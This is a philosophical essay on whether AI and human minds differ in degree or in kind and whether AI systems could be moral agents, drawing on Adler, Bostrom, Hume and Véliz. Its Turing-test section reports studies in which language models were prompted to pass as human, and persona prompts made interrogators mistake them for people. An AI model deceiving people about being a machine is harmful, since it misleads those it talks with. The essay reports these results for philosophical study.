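# Does it matter for moral agency whether human and AI minds differ in degree or in kind?

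## What it means for two minds to differ in degree or in kind

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Adult humans are the standard example. A river that floods a village is not a moral agent, however much harm it does. Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be one is an open question, and one way to approach it is to ask how the system's mind would differ from a human mind. The system might have the same abilities as people to a greater or lesser extent, which would be a difference in degree. Or one of the two minds might have something the other lacks, which would be a difference in kind.

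Suppose a city's welfare office lets an AI system decide whether to stop payments to a family suspected of fraud. The system outperforms people at most intellectual work. It can recall every rule and precedent, makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, and writes a clearer letter of explanation. If it cuts off an honest family, the family is harmed, but does the system wrong them, as a careless or spiteful official would? Anyone who thinks it doesn't has to explain what the official has that the system lacks, and anyone who thinks it does has to explain why being good at most intellectual work is enough. Being good at arithmetic doesn't make a pocket calculator capable of wronging anyone.

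### Agents, patients and the moral instinct

In *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, Baďurová (2024) defines a moral agent as a being that we can hold accountable. She thinks such a being must understand a good deal about the consequences of acting or failing to act, the alternatives, and what it is to hurt someone. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. The family in the example are both agents and patients, while a newborn is only a patient. Baďurová uses children to show that being a patient cannot depend on being an agent, since otherwise nobody would owe care to a child who is not yet a full moral agent.

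Conclusions about one status do not carry over to the other. Even if the welfare system were incapable of wrongdoing, that would not mean people may treat it however they like, nor would being fully answerable for its decisions mean that it could be hurt. There may also be a status in between. The philosopher Mark Rowlands, whom Baďurová discusses, classes animals as "moral subjects", which act on moral grounds without being answerable for what they do. His cases include a captive gorilla that carried an unconscious child to safety. On his view, the gorilla may really have acted out of concern for the child, but it would make no sense to blame her if she had stayed where she was.

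The gorilla may have had something like a moral instinct, meaning a tendency to readily see acts as right or wrong and to be moved by that judgment. A caseworker shows both parts of this instinct when she reads a family's file, senses that something is wrong before she can say what, and picks up the phone. One can imagine a system with only the first part, which labels acts as wrong very accurately but doesn't act on those judgments. Having the instinct is not the same as being a moral agent. A four-year-old who protests when a cake is divided unfairly seems to have the instinct, but no sensible adult holds her fully accountable. Philosophers disagree about whether a being could be a moral agent without the instinct.

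### Adler's three ways of differing

In *The Question About Man*, Adler (2002) complained that people who use the everyday words "degree" and "kind" seldom understand them. The text reprints the opening chapter of a 1967 book in which Mortimer Adler, an American philosopher, asked how human beings differ from everything else on earth, including computers and robots. He thought that philosophers could list the possible answers but could not choose among them without scientific evidence.

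Adler gives the plainest definitions in *Intellect* (2020), a reprint of a chapter he wrote some twenty years after the book. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as two triangles of unequal area do. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks entirely. For example, a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough, and further ones make us surer of the difference without making it greater. Differences in degree don't count against a difference in kind, so a long list of things that chimpanzees do a little and humans do a lot doesn't settle whether humans also do something that chimpanzees never do.

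Adler then divided differences in kind into two types, superficial and radical. A difference in kind is superficial when an underlying difference in degree produces it. For example, you can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, so the three really do differ in kind. But they have the same chemical constitution, and the underlying difference is in the motion of their molecules, which is a matter of degree. The word "superficial" is a little misleading, since such differences can matter a great deal. A difference in kind is radical when no underlying difference in degree explains it, because it comes from something in the constitution of one thing that the other lacks.

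Adler hesitated to give an example of a radical difference. For any case he could think of among inorganic bodies or nonhuman living things, he was fairly confident that somebody would find an underlying difference in degree. He believed that humans differ radically from other animals, but conceded that this would be the only breach in the continuity of nature. His admission is a good reason not to conclude that two minds differ radically just because they differ in kind, since it is possible that nothing in the world differs radically from anything else.

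In an essay in The Great Ideas (2022), an online journal from the centre he co-founded, Adler considered what it would prove if the researcher John Lilly got dolphins to ask and answer questions, as Lilly hoped to. Success would suggest that brain weight matters a great deal, and perhaps that conceptual thought needs a brain above some critical threshold. It would not show whether a big enough brain is sufficient for conceptual thought or only necessary. If it is sufficient, a difference in quantity has produced a difference in kind, and the difference in kind is superficial. If it is only necessary, conceptual thought also requires something else. The same question arises about the size of an AI system.

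### A thousand steps

A small difference in degree can produce a superficial difference in kind. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and that errors are independent and never corrected. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*^1000. At 99% accuracy per step, it succeeds about 0.004% of the time, or once in some 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 37% of the time.

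| Accuracy per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The two weaker systems differ only in how often they make mistakes. One errs once in a hundred steps and the other once in a thousand. On a task of ten steps, an observer would hardly notice the difference. But someone who watched each system attempt the long task a hundred times would almost certainly report that one can do it and the other can't, and might look for a missing faculty of planning or persistence to explain why.

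A strict reader of Adler could object that this isn't a difference in kind, because the weaker system does finish now and then. Adler called such cases merely "apparent" differences in kind, which reduce to differences in degree. The objection holds if the property in question is having some chance of finishing, since both systems have that, but it fails if the property is being reliable enough to use, say finishing at least one time in four. Then only one system has the property, and the difference in error rate fully explains why.

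### Choosing the property

Whether two things differ in degree or in kind can therefore depend on which property is compared and how it is described. Adler's triangle and circle differ in kind with respect to angles, but they differ in degree with respect to area, since both have one. Even the difference in angles depends on the description. If the property is "having corners", the figures differ in kind because only the triangle has it, but if it is "number of corners", they differ in degree, with three and zero on the same scale.

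Minds can be compared on many more properties than triangles can. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the research institute's reply to a critic, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A single figure for such a machine's "overall intelligence" would hide both what it does superbly and what it cannot do at all. If intelligence were one quantity, every difference in intelligence would be a difference in degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accuses Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two well-known writers on advanced AI, of assuming that it is. The online comment *Am I right in thinking you had very low expectations?* quotes the charge and calls it unfair because Bostrom's argument does not need intelligence to have a single dimension.

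How large a difference seems also depends on how closely one looks. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, Bostrom says that the gap between a dull person and a clever one seems large to us, but that their minds are almost indistinguishable on a less parochial view. The difference still matters for some purposes, such as deciding which of them to hire.

The distinction is still not arbitrary, because once someone specifies the property and how much of it counts as having it, there is a fact about whether both minds have it. The mistake people make in practice is to claim that AI systems differ from us "in kind" or "only in degree" without saying in what respect.

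### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Writers on AI tend to distinguish differences in degree from differences in kind using Bostrom's scheme rather than Adler's. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides such intellects into three forms, described in *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves when it gains members or is better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, but it is not necessarily faster or better at the tasks humans can do.

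Speed and the number of minds in a collective are plainly matters of degree, but quality is harder to classify. In *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, Pablo and Leo define quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The phrase is ambiguous, since "qualitatively" suggests a difference in kind and "much more" suggests one in degree. Bostrom explains the idea by analogy with the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without a particular cognitive capacity. The first analogy doesn't settle the question, because the nature of that gap is disputed. Darwin thought it was a difference of degree and not of kind, and Adler thought the opposite.

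The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar distinction two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind that merely thinks fast "weakly" superhuman and asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed. It is hard to believe that a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight, but Vinge added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. If so, the dog is limited by how its brain is put together, though the example leaves open whether the better wiring would need a new component or only more of the old ones in a better arrangement.

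Some members of the reading group doubted that quality is separate from speed. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one of them noted that a person with pencil and paper can, in principle, carry out the steps of any computation, so a quality superintelligence would only be doing what we could do ourselves, enormously faster. Another participant replied that carrying out a procedure is different from finding the right one. A monkey with an unlimited computer would know that it wanted bananas, but not how to use the computer to get them.

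A further reply in the same discussion comes closest to answering the question. If you speed a system up gradually, the time it needs for each task falls gradually, but if you improve its quality gradually, the time for certain tasks can drop suddenly. The participant gave the example of a program that looks for approximate solutions. As its approximations steadily improve, it suddenly becomes able to solve a problem that requires an answer within 15% of the best possible one. This difference in kind is superficial, because the sudden change in what the program can do comes from a gradual improvement.

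Another participant noted that speed can also improve quality, because more trials mean fewer errors. If the 99% system from the table does every step three times and goes with the majority, and its errors are independent, its accuracy per step rises to about 99.97% and it finishes the thousand steps about 74% of the time. With three times the work, a system that looked incapable usually succeeds. Voting doesn't help a system that makes the same mistake every time, and it presumably wouldn't help the dog either.

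"Quality" in Bostrom's scheme is therefore best read as a difference in kind in the tasks a mind can do, which could itself be caused by a large enough difference in degree. Bostrom holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so all of them could eventually do the same tasks. That would be surprising if the forms were radically different.

### Two questions that look like one

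Bostrom's scheme sorts minds by the intellectual work they can do, but the welfare office needs more than intellectual work. In another passage on organism.earth, he says his definition of collective superintelligence does not imply that a more collectively intelligent society is wiser, where wisdom means getting the important things approximately right. His 1998 definition included wisdom, so a superintelligence in that sense has good judgement by definition, but this does not tell us whether any particular system has good judgement.

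People who ask whether AI minds differ from ours in degree or in kind often want to know whether an AI system could be a moral agent, but that is a separate question. The caseworker has blood and the welfare system doesn't, which is a difference in kind by Adler's definition, but nobody thinks blood makes her answerable. A difference in degree, meanwhile, can matter a great deal. A child's grasp of what her actions will do to other people grows gradually from almost nothing to an adult's. This is clearly a difference in degree, yet it largely explains why we blame the adult and not the infant. Baďurová concludes that moral agency itself comes in degrees. One could also hold that it is what John Rawls called a range property, which everything within certain limits has equally, however much it varies inside them.

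An argument that an AI system is not a moral agent because its mind differs in kind from ours therefore needs a further premise about what moral agency requires and whether the system lacks it. An argument that a system is a moral agent like us because its mind differs only in degree also needs a further premise, since the system could have some of what agency requires but not enough. Adler's premise was that only human beings have conceptual thought and free will, and he suspected that no account of the brain, however complete, would explain either.

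## The view that moral agency needs something immaterial

Adler (2007), in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, built an argument about moral responsibility on that premise. The text reprints a lecture he gave in August 1967, and the argument runs as follows:

1. A person in the full sense is a being with moral responsibility.
2. Moral responsibility requires free choice.
3. Free choice requires a kind of cause that is not physical.
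4. If the brain is enough to explain conceptual thought, human beings are wholly physical and contain no such cause.
5. So human beings are persons in the full sense only if the brain is not enough, which would make them radically different in kind from the rest of nature.

If the caseworker's decision to cut off the family is just chemistry in her brain, caused by earlier chemistry, it can seem that she had no more choice than the river that floods the village. Adler hardly defends the claim that free choice needs a non-physical cause, appealing only to "the best understanding of what is involved in free will."

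On this argument, no machine made only of matter can be a moral agent, however clever it is. The argument also puts human responsibility at risk. If the welfare system turned out to have conceptual thought, Adler would conclude that the caseworker is probably wholly physical too, and that neither of them is responsible for anything.

### Why a brain might not be enough

Adler's positive argument that thought needs more than a brain came from Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas. In the broadcast lecture *Man and machine*, Adler (1966) reduced it to four propositions. We use concepts to grasp what many things have in common, as the concept of a triangle covers triangles of every size. To do that, a concept must itself be universal. But whatever exists in matter is individual, so anything universal must exist immaterially. A material organ such as the brain therefore can't fully explain conceptual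 thought.

Rats can learn to react in the same way to triangles of different sizes, which looks like a counterexample. Adler replied that the rat treats the shapes alike without understanding any of them as a member of a class. He didn't think brain injuries that destroy understanding counted against his view either. They show only that thought needs a brain, which nobody denied, and Aquinas already knew about them in the thirteenth century.

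The doubtful step in Adler's argument is that a concept must itself be universal. The printed word "triangle" is a particular patch of ink, yet it applies to every triangle. Perhaps a pattern in a brain can do the same. Adler could answer that the ink means something only because a mind reads it. That is true, but then the question is how anything material comes to have a meaning, and the fact that material things are individuals doesn't settle that.

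Adler expected few scientists to find this argument persuasive. As The New York Review of Books observed when his book came out, he rested his case instead on a prediction about what engineers would fail to build.

### The conversation test

The prediction goes back to René Descartes, who thought that a machine could imitate an ape perfectly but not a human being. He accepted that a machine could be built to cry out when touched, but thought that none could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. Adler read this as a challenge. If someone built a machine that converses as people do, Descartes would have to admit that matter can think.

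Alan Turing, the British mathematician, devised the form of the test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is which. Both players may lie. Adler (2004), in *The Challenge to the Computer*, a reprinted chapter of the 1967 book, set further conditions on the machine. Its programmers must not have fixed its output in advance. It had to start with only "infant programming", roughly the connections a baby has at birth, and then learn English from its own experience and teaching. It didn't have to work like a brain, just as an aeroplane flies without copying the mechanics of a bird.

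Adler thought a machine that could converse would prove that matter can think and that humans differ from the rest of nature only superficially in kind. Talking dolphins would not prove this, because they might have an immaterial factor of their own. But people would have built the machine from material parts, and he thought only someone who believed in "ghosts or pixies" could suppose that it contained anything else. A machine's failure to converse would be weaker evidence, because the engineers might be at fault, though repeated failure would make it more and more probable that matter cannot think. By Adler's own figures, the machines of his day had about a thousand transistors, while a brain has at least ten billion neurons, so their failures can't have been strong evidence. He expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years.

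### How the test stands

The most careful attempt so far came almost 60 years later. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator messaged a person and a program on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Most of the programs were large language models, which learn to produce language from large amounts of text. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules.

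Some models got a short prompt with background, such as recent news, and instructions to take part in a Turing test and convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got a "persona" prompt, with instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human; guessing would produce 50%. The last column comes from a later experiment with 15-minute games, in which GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

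| Program | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
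| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

GPT-4.5 did better than the people it competed against when it had the persona, but the undergraduates could usually spot it when it didn't. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can seem human but are less able to work out how to do so.

The persona matters a good deal for Turing's purposes but less for Adler's, because Descartes asked whether a machine can converse, not whether it can hide that it is a machine. Not knowing something was among the most reliable signs of a human witness, but a model that is caught because it knows too much has still followed the conversation and replied to what the interrogator wrote.

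But these games were far from a test of whether a machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and a typical five-minute game had eight messages. Adler's scoring would have made passing even easier. He said in the lecture that an interrogator who wasn't guessing would have to be right 85% or 90% of the time. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in about 77% of the five-minute games, so ELIZA, a few pages of rules from the 1960s, would pass by that standard. It clearly failed by the stricter standard that Jones and Bergen used. Turing's standard was different from both. According to *Who are you?* (2026), he asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as in a version of the game where a man pretends to be a woman, and the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come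 from a separate prediction about the year 2000.

Tests without a time limit have had mixed results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed a three-player game of unrestricted length. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected it to fail because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from. They also let the model write its own role prompt from the game description given to the human players, which partly answers Bergen's doubt. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and 3 were undecided. The judges did worst when they relied on slang and spelling as signs of a human author.

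Thirty-six games are too few to show that people can't tell the difference, because judges who would be right two-thirds of the time over a long series could easily produce a result like this one. Still, the machines' run of failures, which was supposed to support Adler's view, has ended, even in longer games.

### What a defender can still say

Given how Adler worded his test, a defender can reply that nobody has run it. Large language models are not programmed computers in his sense, since no engineer writes their answers and they make mistakes that no broken part explains. But they also don't start out like infants and learn from their own experience. They learn from a huge amount of text by people who already have conceptual thought, and developers then train them further to answer well. A defender can say that the thought in the conversation is borrowed, so it isn't evidence that the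 model is intelligent, just as a recording of a philosopher isn't evidence that the record is intelligent.

The comparison of AI models to recordings of human thought shouldn't be dismissed, but unlike recordings, models can answer new questions. Anyone who holds that conceptual thought needs something immaterial must therefore deny that models have conceptual thought at all. Granting that models have it, and objecting only that they learned it from people, would concede that a material thing can think. The objection also wouldn't separate models from humans, since people learn to talk from other people too.

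Another reply, that conversation was the wrong test, is inconsistent with what Adler wrote. He granted that human thinking may involve much more than Turing's game, but held that a robot able to play the game would still meet his criterion for conceptual thought. He couldn't easily have said anything else, because speech was his evidence that people have conceptual thought and other animals lack it. Anyone who rejects that evidence for machines needs new evidence that animals such as chimpanzees lack conceptual thought.

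Descartes could, however, have asked for a harder conversation. He required a machine to be able to reply to anything, and Jones and Bergen themselves propose games of several hours, expert interrogators and rewards for judging correctly. This seems to me the fairest of the replies, though it becomes weaker with each longer test that a machine passes.

Adler's argument also leaves a gap. A machine that thinks would show that thought doesn't need an immaterial factor, but it wouldn't show that human beings lack one, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers though birds have them. Someone could hold that machines do with matter alone what people do with the help of something immaterial. But then the fact that people think would no longer give us any reason to believe in the immaterial factor. The case for it would rest entirely on free choice, through the argument that people are responsible,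 so they must choose freely, so something in them must be immaterial.

### Does free choice need a non-physical cause?

Compatibilists, who think free choice can exist in a wholly physical world, reject the last of those inferences. On a typical compatibilist account, the caseworker chooses freely if she understands the reasons for and against stopping the payments, would have decided otherwise if the reasons had been different, and acts without anyone forcing her. A purely physical being could meet all these conditions. We excuse people because they were coerced, deceived or out of their minds, never merely because their brains were involved in the decision.

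The best reply starts from manipulation. Suppose a surgeon secretly rewires the caseworker's brain overnight so that she despises poor families. In the morning she reads the file, weighs the reasons as a contemptuous person would, and cuts the family off. Nobody is forcing her, and stronger evidence that the family was honest would have changed her mind. Yet most of us would blame the surgeon rather than her. Why should we blame an ordinary caseworker, whose brain was shaped by genes and an upbringing she didn't choose? The philosopher Derk Pereboom has developed an argument along these lines. It applies especially strongly to the welfare system, because the system's developers deliberately shaped whatever motives it has.

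A compatibilist can answer that the surgeon bypassed the caseworker's ability to examine and revise her own values, whereas a normal upbringing helps create that ability. This answer is still disputed. But even if it fails, the surgeon's case suggests only that people aren't responsible when causes outside them settle what they do, not that responsibility requires something immaterial. Physical processes that earlier events don't fully determine would also keep outside causes from settling her choices, although it is hard to see how chance would make a choice more her own. An immaterial intellect would presumably have a character too. If it didn't choose that character, the surgeon's case raises the same doubt about its responsibility. If it did, we need to know how, and calling the intellect immaterial doesn't explain that. Adler's third step is the weakest part of his argument, whether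 or not machines can hold a conversation.

### The Catholic position

The Catholic Church draws the line between people and machines in much the same place as Adler, but its view doesn't depend on the result of a test. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval, mentions the Turing test only as an example of a functional view of intelligence. Word on Fire's *‘Antiqua et Nova’ on Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary from a Catholic media organisation, quotes the departments as granting AI sophisticated abilities "to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". Adler had warned in 1967 that a machine that passed the test would force Christians to give up several dogmas, including free will and the special creation of human beings. The departments don't accept this, so a chatbot's success or failure wouldn't count for or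 against their view.

Paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova* calls only the human being "truly a moral agent", one who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) takes the same position with greater authority, since an encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching. Leo writes that AI systems have no experiences, no body, and no joy or pain, and that they do not mature through relationships. He also says they have no moral conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences. He adds that they may simulate empathy but do not understand what they produce.

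Some of the grounds in these documents depend on a soul. In the note, free will and the intellect's power to reach beyond the material world both belong to the soul. In a passage reproduced in Spirituality & Practice's *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo traces human dignity to the Holy Spirit. Someone who doesn't believe in souls has no reason to accept these grounds, and no experiment on a machine would give them one.

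One can appeal to experience, a body, relationships and conscience without assuming a soul, though the Church itself doesn't separate them from it. The Church teaches that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, and that the soul is not an extra component inside the body. Adler's "immaterial factor", by contrast, sounds like such a component. The grounds other than the soul differ a good deal in strength.

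Having a body seems to contribute little to moral agency by itself. A paralysed woman who can move only her eyes can still betray a friend, and engineers can put an AI system in a robot. Relationships matter more, since people learn what they owe one another largely by disappointing and forgiving each other over years. But this is how humans become moral agents, and a system that remembered the same families for a decade might learn something similar. Conscience is closest to what moral agency means, which makes it the hardest to use as evidence. The welfare system produces verdicts about right and wrong, but the dispute is about whether it is judging or only imitating judging. Bearing responsibility is hard to use as evidence for the same reason.

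If we set the soul aside, none of these differences has to be radical or permanent, because a different design might remove any of them. Experience is the hardest to dismiss, since nobody knows how to build it or check that it is there. It is also clearly connected to morality, because a system that has never felt hunger or fear may know every rule about stopping payments and still not grasp what stopping them does to the family.

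## The view that moral agency needs feeling

Sentimentalists, the philosophers who trace morality to feeling rather than reason, think that a system that doesn't care what happens to the family can't be a moral agent, however well it knows the rules. Their view assumes only that caring is different from knowing and that even complete knowledge wouldn't amount to caring, so it doesn't require a soul.

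### Hutcheson and Hume

Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who taught at Glasgow, argued in the 1720s that people have a moral sense in addition to senses such as sight and hearing. Walschots (2017), in *Hutcheson and Kant*, sets out his reasoning. For Hutcheson, a sense is a power to receive perceptions of a certain kind whether we want to or not. When two perceptions have nothing in common except that both are sensations, they must come from different senses. A fertile field is good because it benefits its owner, but we admire a friend's generosity even when someone else benefits. Without a moral sense, Hutcheson thought, we would value the friend only as we value the field. In his account, the moral sense responds with a unique pleasure to benevolence, the desire for other people's happiness for its own sake. He thought people disagree about right and wrong because education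 and custom lead them to see benevolence in different places.

Hutcheson moves too quickly from a special kind of perception to a special sense. Coffee and wet dog smell very different, but we smell both with the same sense. He could reply that two smells have more in common than a smell and a sound. But then he would have to say how much likeness is enough for a single sense, and the pleasure of watching a kind act may be more like other pleasures than he allowed.

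The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Francis Hutcheson* traces part of his great influence in Scotland to his dealings with David Hume, among others. Hume gave the sentimentalist view its best-known arguments, which don't depend on how many senses people have. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can do sums and work out what causes what, but something else has to make a person want to act on the results. A merchant adds up what he owes only because he wants to pay his debts. The caseworker may work out that stopping the payments will lead to an eviction, but if she is indifferent to evictions, knowing how they come about won't make her want to cause or prevent one.

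Hume added that reason can't hold back a passion either, because only an opposing impulse could do that, and reason can't produce one. In his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or when the person chooses means that won't work. He accepted that it therefore isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

Hume makes his argument about morality later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He argues that morality moves people. They hold back from acts they think unjust and do tedious things because they feel obliged to, and if they didn't, teaching morality would be pointless. Since reason alone moves nobody, he concludes that the difference between right and wrong can't come from reason alone. He still gives reason a large role. The caseworker, for example, needs it to find out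 whether the family is honest.

Hume supported this with the example of an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that eventually overshadows and kills it. He argued that the sapling has the same relation to the oak as a child who murders a parent has to that parent, so if wrongness were a relation that reason could discover, the sapling would be guilty. One objection is that the child meant to kill and the sapling didn't. Hume answered that the will is only a different cause of the same relation. This is one of his weaker replies, since intention is what makes a killing a murder and reason can discover intention too, but his argument from motivation doesn't depend on the oak example.

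Some philosophers held that right and wrong bind every rational being. Hume objected that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," so they would have to prove that knowing what is right necessarily moves the will, even in minds that are otherwise immensely different. He thought that only experience can show whether one thing moves another, and we have no experience of minds so unlike ours.

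Hume also thought that we feel that an act is wrong rather than infer it, and psychologists have found some support for this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* describes how Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together after taking extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants condemned the pair and mentioned birth defects. When he reminded them of the precautions, they still said it was just wrong. According to the encyclopedia, most researchers now accept that many moral verdicts are immediate but that people can also reason their way to new ones. That fits Hume's account of everyday judgement, though it doesn't show whether the reasoned verdicts would motivate someone who had no feelings.

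### The argument for a difference in kind

Put in modern terms, and with intelligence in place of Hume's "reason", the argument runs as follows:

1. Moral judgement involves being moved by what matters to others.
2. No amount of inference, memory or speed entails being moved by anything.
3. So a being could gain intelligence without limit and never acquire a moral instinct.
4. So the moral instinct differs in kind from the abilities that make up intelligence.

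Some philosophers think a person can make a moral judgement without being moved to act on it. Imagine a burnt-out caseworker who knows she ought to ring the family but can't bring herself to care. She still seems to be making a correct moral judgement. If so, the ability to tell right from wrong could come with intelligence after all, and only the tendency to act on it would need something more. A sentimentalist can answer that her judgement is left over from a time when such judgements did move her, and that someone who had never been moved by one would use the word "wrong" without understanding it.

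Rationalists, who trace morality to reason, reject the claim that a being can be intelligent without being moved by reasons. They think that properly understanding certain reasons includes being moved by them. If they are right, a being that never acquired a moral instinct would have failed to understand something, so its intelligence would be limited.

Even if both premises are true, the argument establishes only that intelligence can exist without concern for others. Intelligence might still usually bring such concern with it, in people or in machines, just as tall people usually weigh more even though being tall doesn't entail being heavy. The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, also leaves this possibility open.

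The last step also doesn't show that the difference is radical in Adler's sense. Concern for others might appear once a mind can represent other minds in enough detail, even though concern isn't part of any definition of intelligence. The difference in kind would then be superficial, like the one between ice and steam.

Another difficulty is that the argument separates all wanting from reasoning, so it doesn't set morality apart from the other things we want. No amount of memory or speed entails wanting to win at chess, so by the same steps a love of chess differs in kind from intelligence, and so do hunger, ambition and an interest in stamps. Hume could accept this result, because he thought it absurd to suppose that nature gave us a separate instinct for each duty, and he looked for a few general principles behind all of them. Hutcheson couldn't, because he wanted a sense that deals only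 with moral goodness.

An AI system that pursues a goal already has something that functions as a desire. A chess program, for example, selects moves that lead towards winning. The open question about such systems is therefore whether anything in them amounts to caring about people.

### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents unless they are sentient, by which she means able to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombie behaves exactly as a moral agent does. It gives to charity, keeps some promises and betrays some friends, but it never feels pain, sympathy or guilt. She thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of the decisions they make, such as who gets a job or a prison sentence. These algorithms plainly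 affect people for good and ill, but hurricanes do too, and they are not moral agents. She concludes that a moral zombie could not be a moral agent.

Véliz's main reason is that a zombie wouldn't understand what it was doing. Suppose one is standing on your foot, and it steps off when you say that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the reason you gave, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping has an instruction to help people with loads, but no idea what aching arms feel like. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by extrapolating from other pains, but a system that has never felt anything has nothing to extrapolate from. For such a system, Véliz says, values are items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. The welfare system could always rank a family's hardship above the city's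 savings without understanding what it was ranking.

Véliz also argues that a zombie couldn't be accountable. We blame people for ill will, or for not caring enough to check, and a being that feels nothing can do neither. Punishing it would only be for show, since a robot locked in a cell can't suffer from losing a freedom it doesn't value. People harmed by an algorithm seek redress from whoever designed, commissioned or supervised it, and Véliz fears that treating the algorithm as an agent would let the humans behind it escape responsibility.

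Véliz calls her view Humean, but it goes further than Hume's argument that action needs a passion. She also holds that a mind without pain could not understand pain. (Hume might have agreed on other grounds, since he held that our simplest ideas are copies of earlier experiences.) And she makes felt pleasure and pain essential to being moved, while Hume thought that some passions are so calm that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel.

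Véliz's claim about understanding is plausible, but it is hard to say how much feeling such understanding requires. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and we don't excuse them for hurting others. Véliz can reply that they still feel fear, grief and disappointment, which seems right. But a being that had only ever felt mild boredom would also be sentient, and it would hardly understand an eviction better than the welfare system does. It is also possible to understand much about harm without having felt it. A zombie standing on your foot can know that you badly want it to step off, that you would pay to get it off, and that you will limp for a week. If it steps off because you want it to, it has arguably responded to a reason, though it may have missed part of what makes that reason strong.

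Some of her supporting points are out of date. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, and that an algorithm that follows rules will always rely on stand-ins for morality. A rule against making people cry, for example, goes wrong when a child needs a vaccination. These remarks suit the programs she had in mind, such as those that target poor and desperate people with advertisements for expensive, nearly worthless American colleges. But large language models don't work from a list of such rules, and they change their answers or decline tasks when someone gives them an argument. This doesn't prove that they act for moral reasons, but the case against their moral agency now has to rest on their lack of feeling rather than their rigidity.

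The worry about letting people escape responsibility is a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but it isn't evidence about whether the system is a moral agent. A court can hold both a lorry driver and the company that told him to skip his breaks responsible. Véliz also says algorithms couldn't have acted otherwise, given their design and input. A compatibilist would say the same may be true of the caseworker, given her brain and the file in front of her.

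### Whether a reason can move someone by itself

Rationalists such as the philosopher Thomas Nagel think that seeing a reason to act is enough to move you, without a separate present desire. For example, you buy painkillers today for the toothache you expect tomorrow. If the thought of your own future pain can move you, perhaps the thought of someone else's pain can too. The caseworker may dislike the family and feel no sympathy for them, but still pick up the phone because she sees that the evidence against them is poor.

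Hume would say that she has a calm passion, perhaps for fairness or for doing her job properly, and that she mistakes it for reason because it causes no emotional disturbance. But it's hard to see how anyone could tell a calm passion from a judgement that moves people to act by itself. If the only sign of the passion is that she acted, then the claim that every action needs a passion could never be shown false. The claim also no longer excludes machines, because a system that reliably acted for other people's sake would show the same sign.

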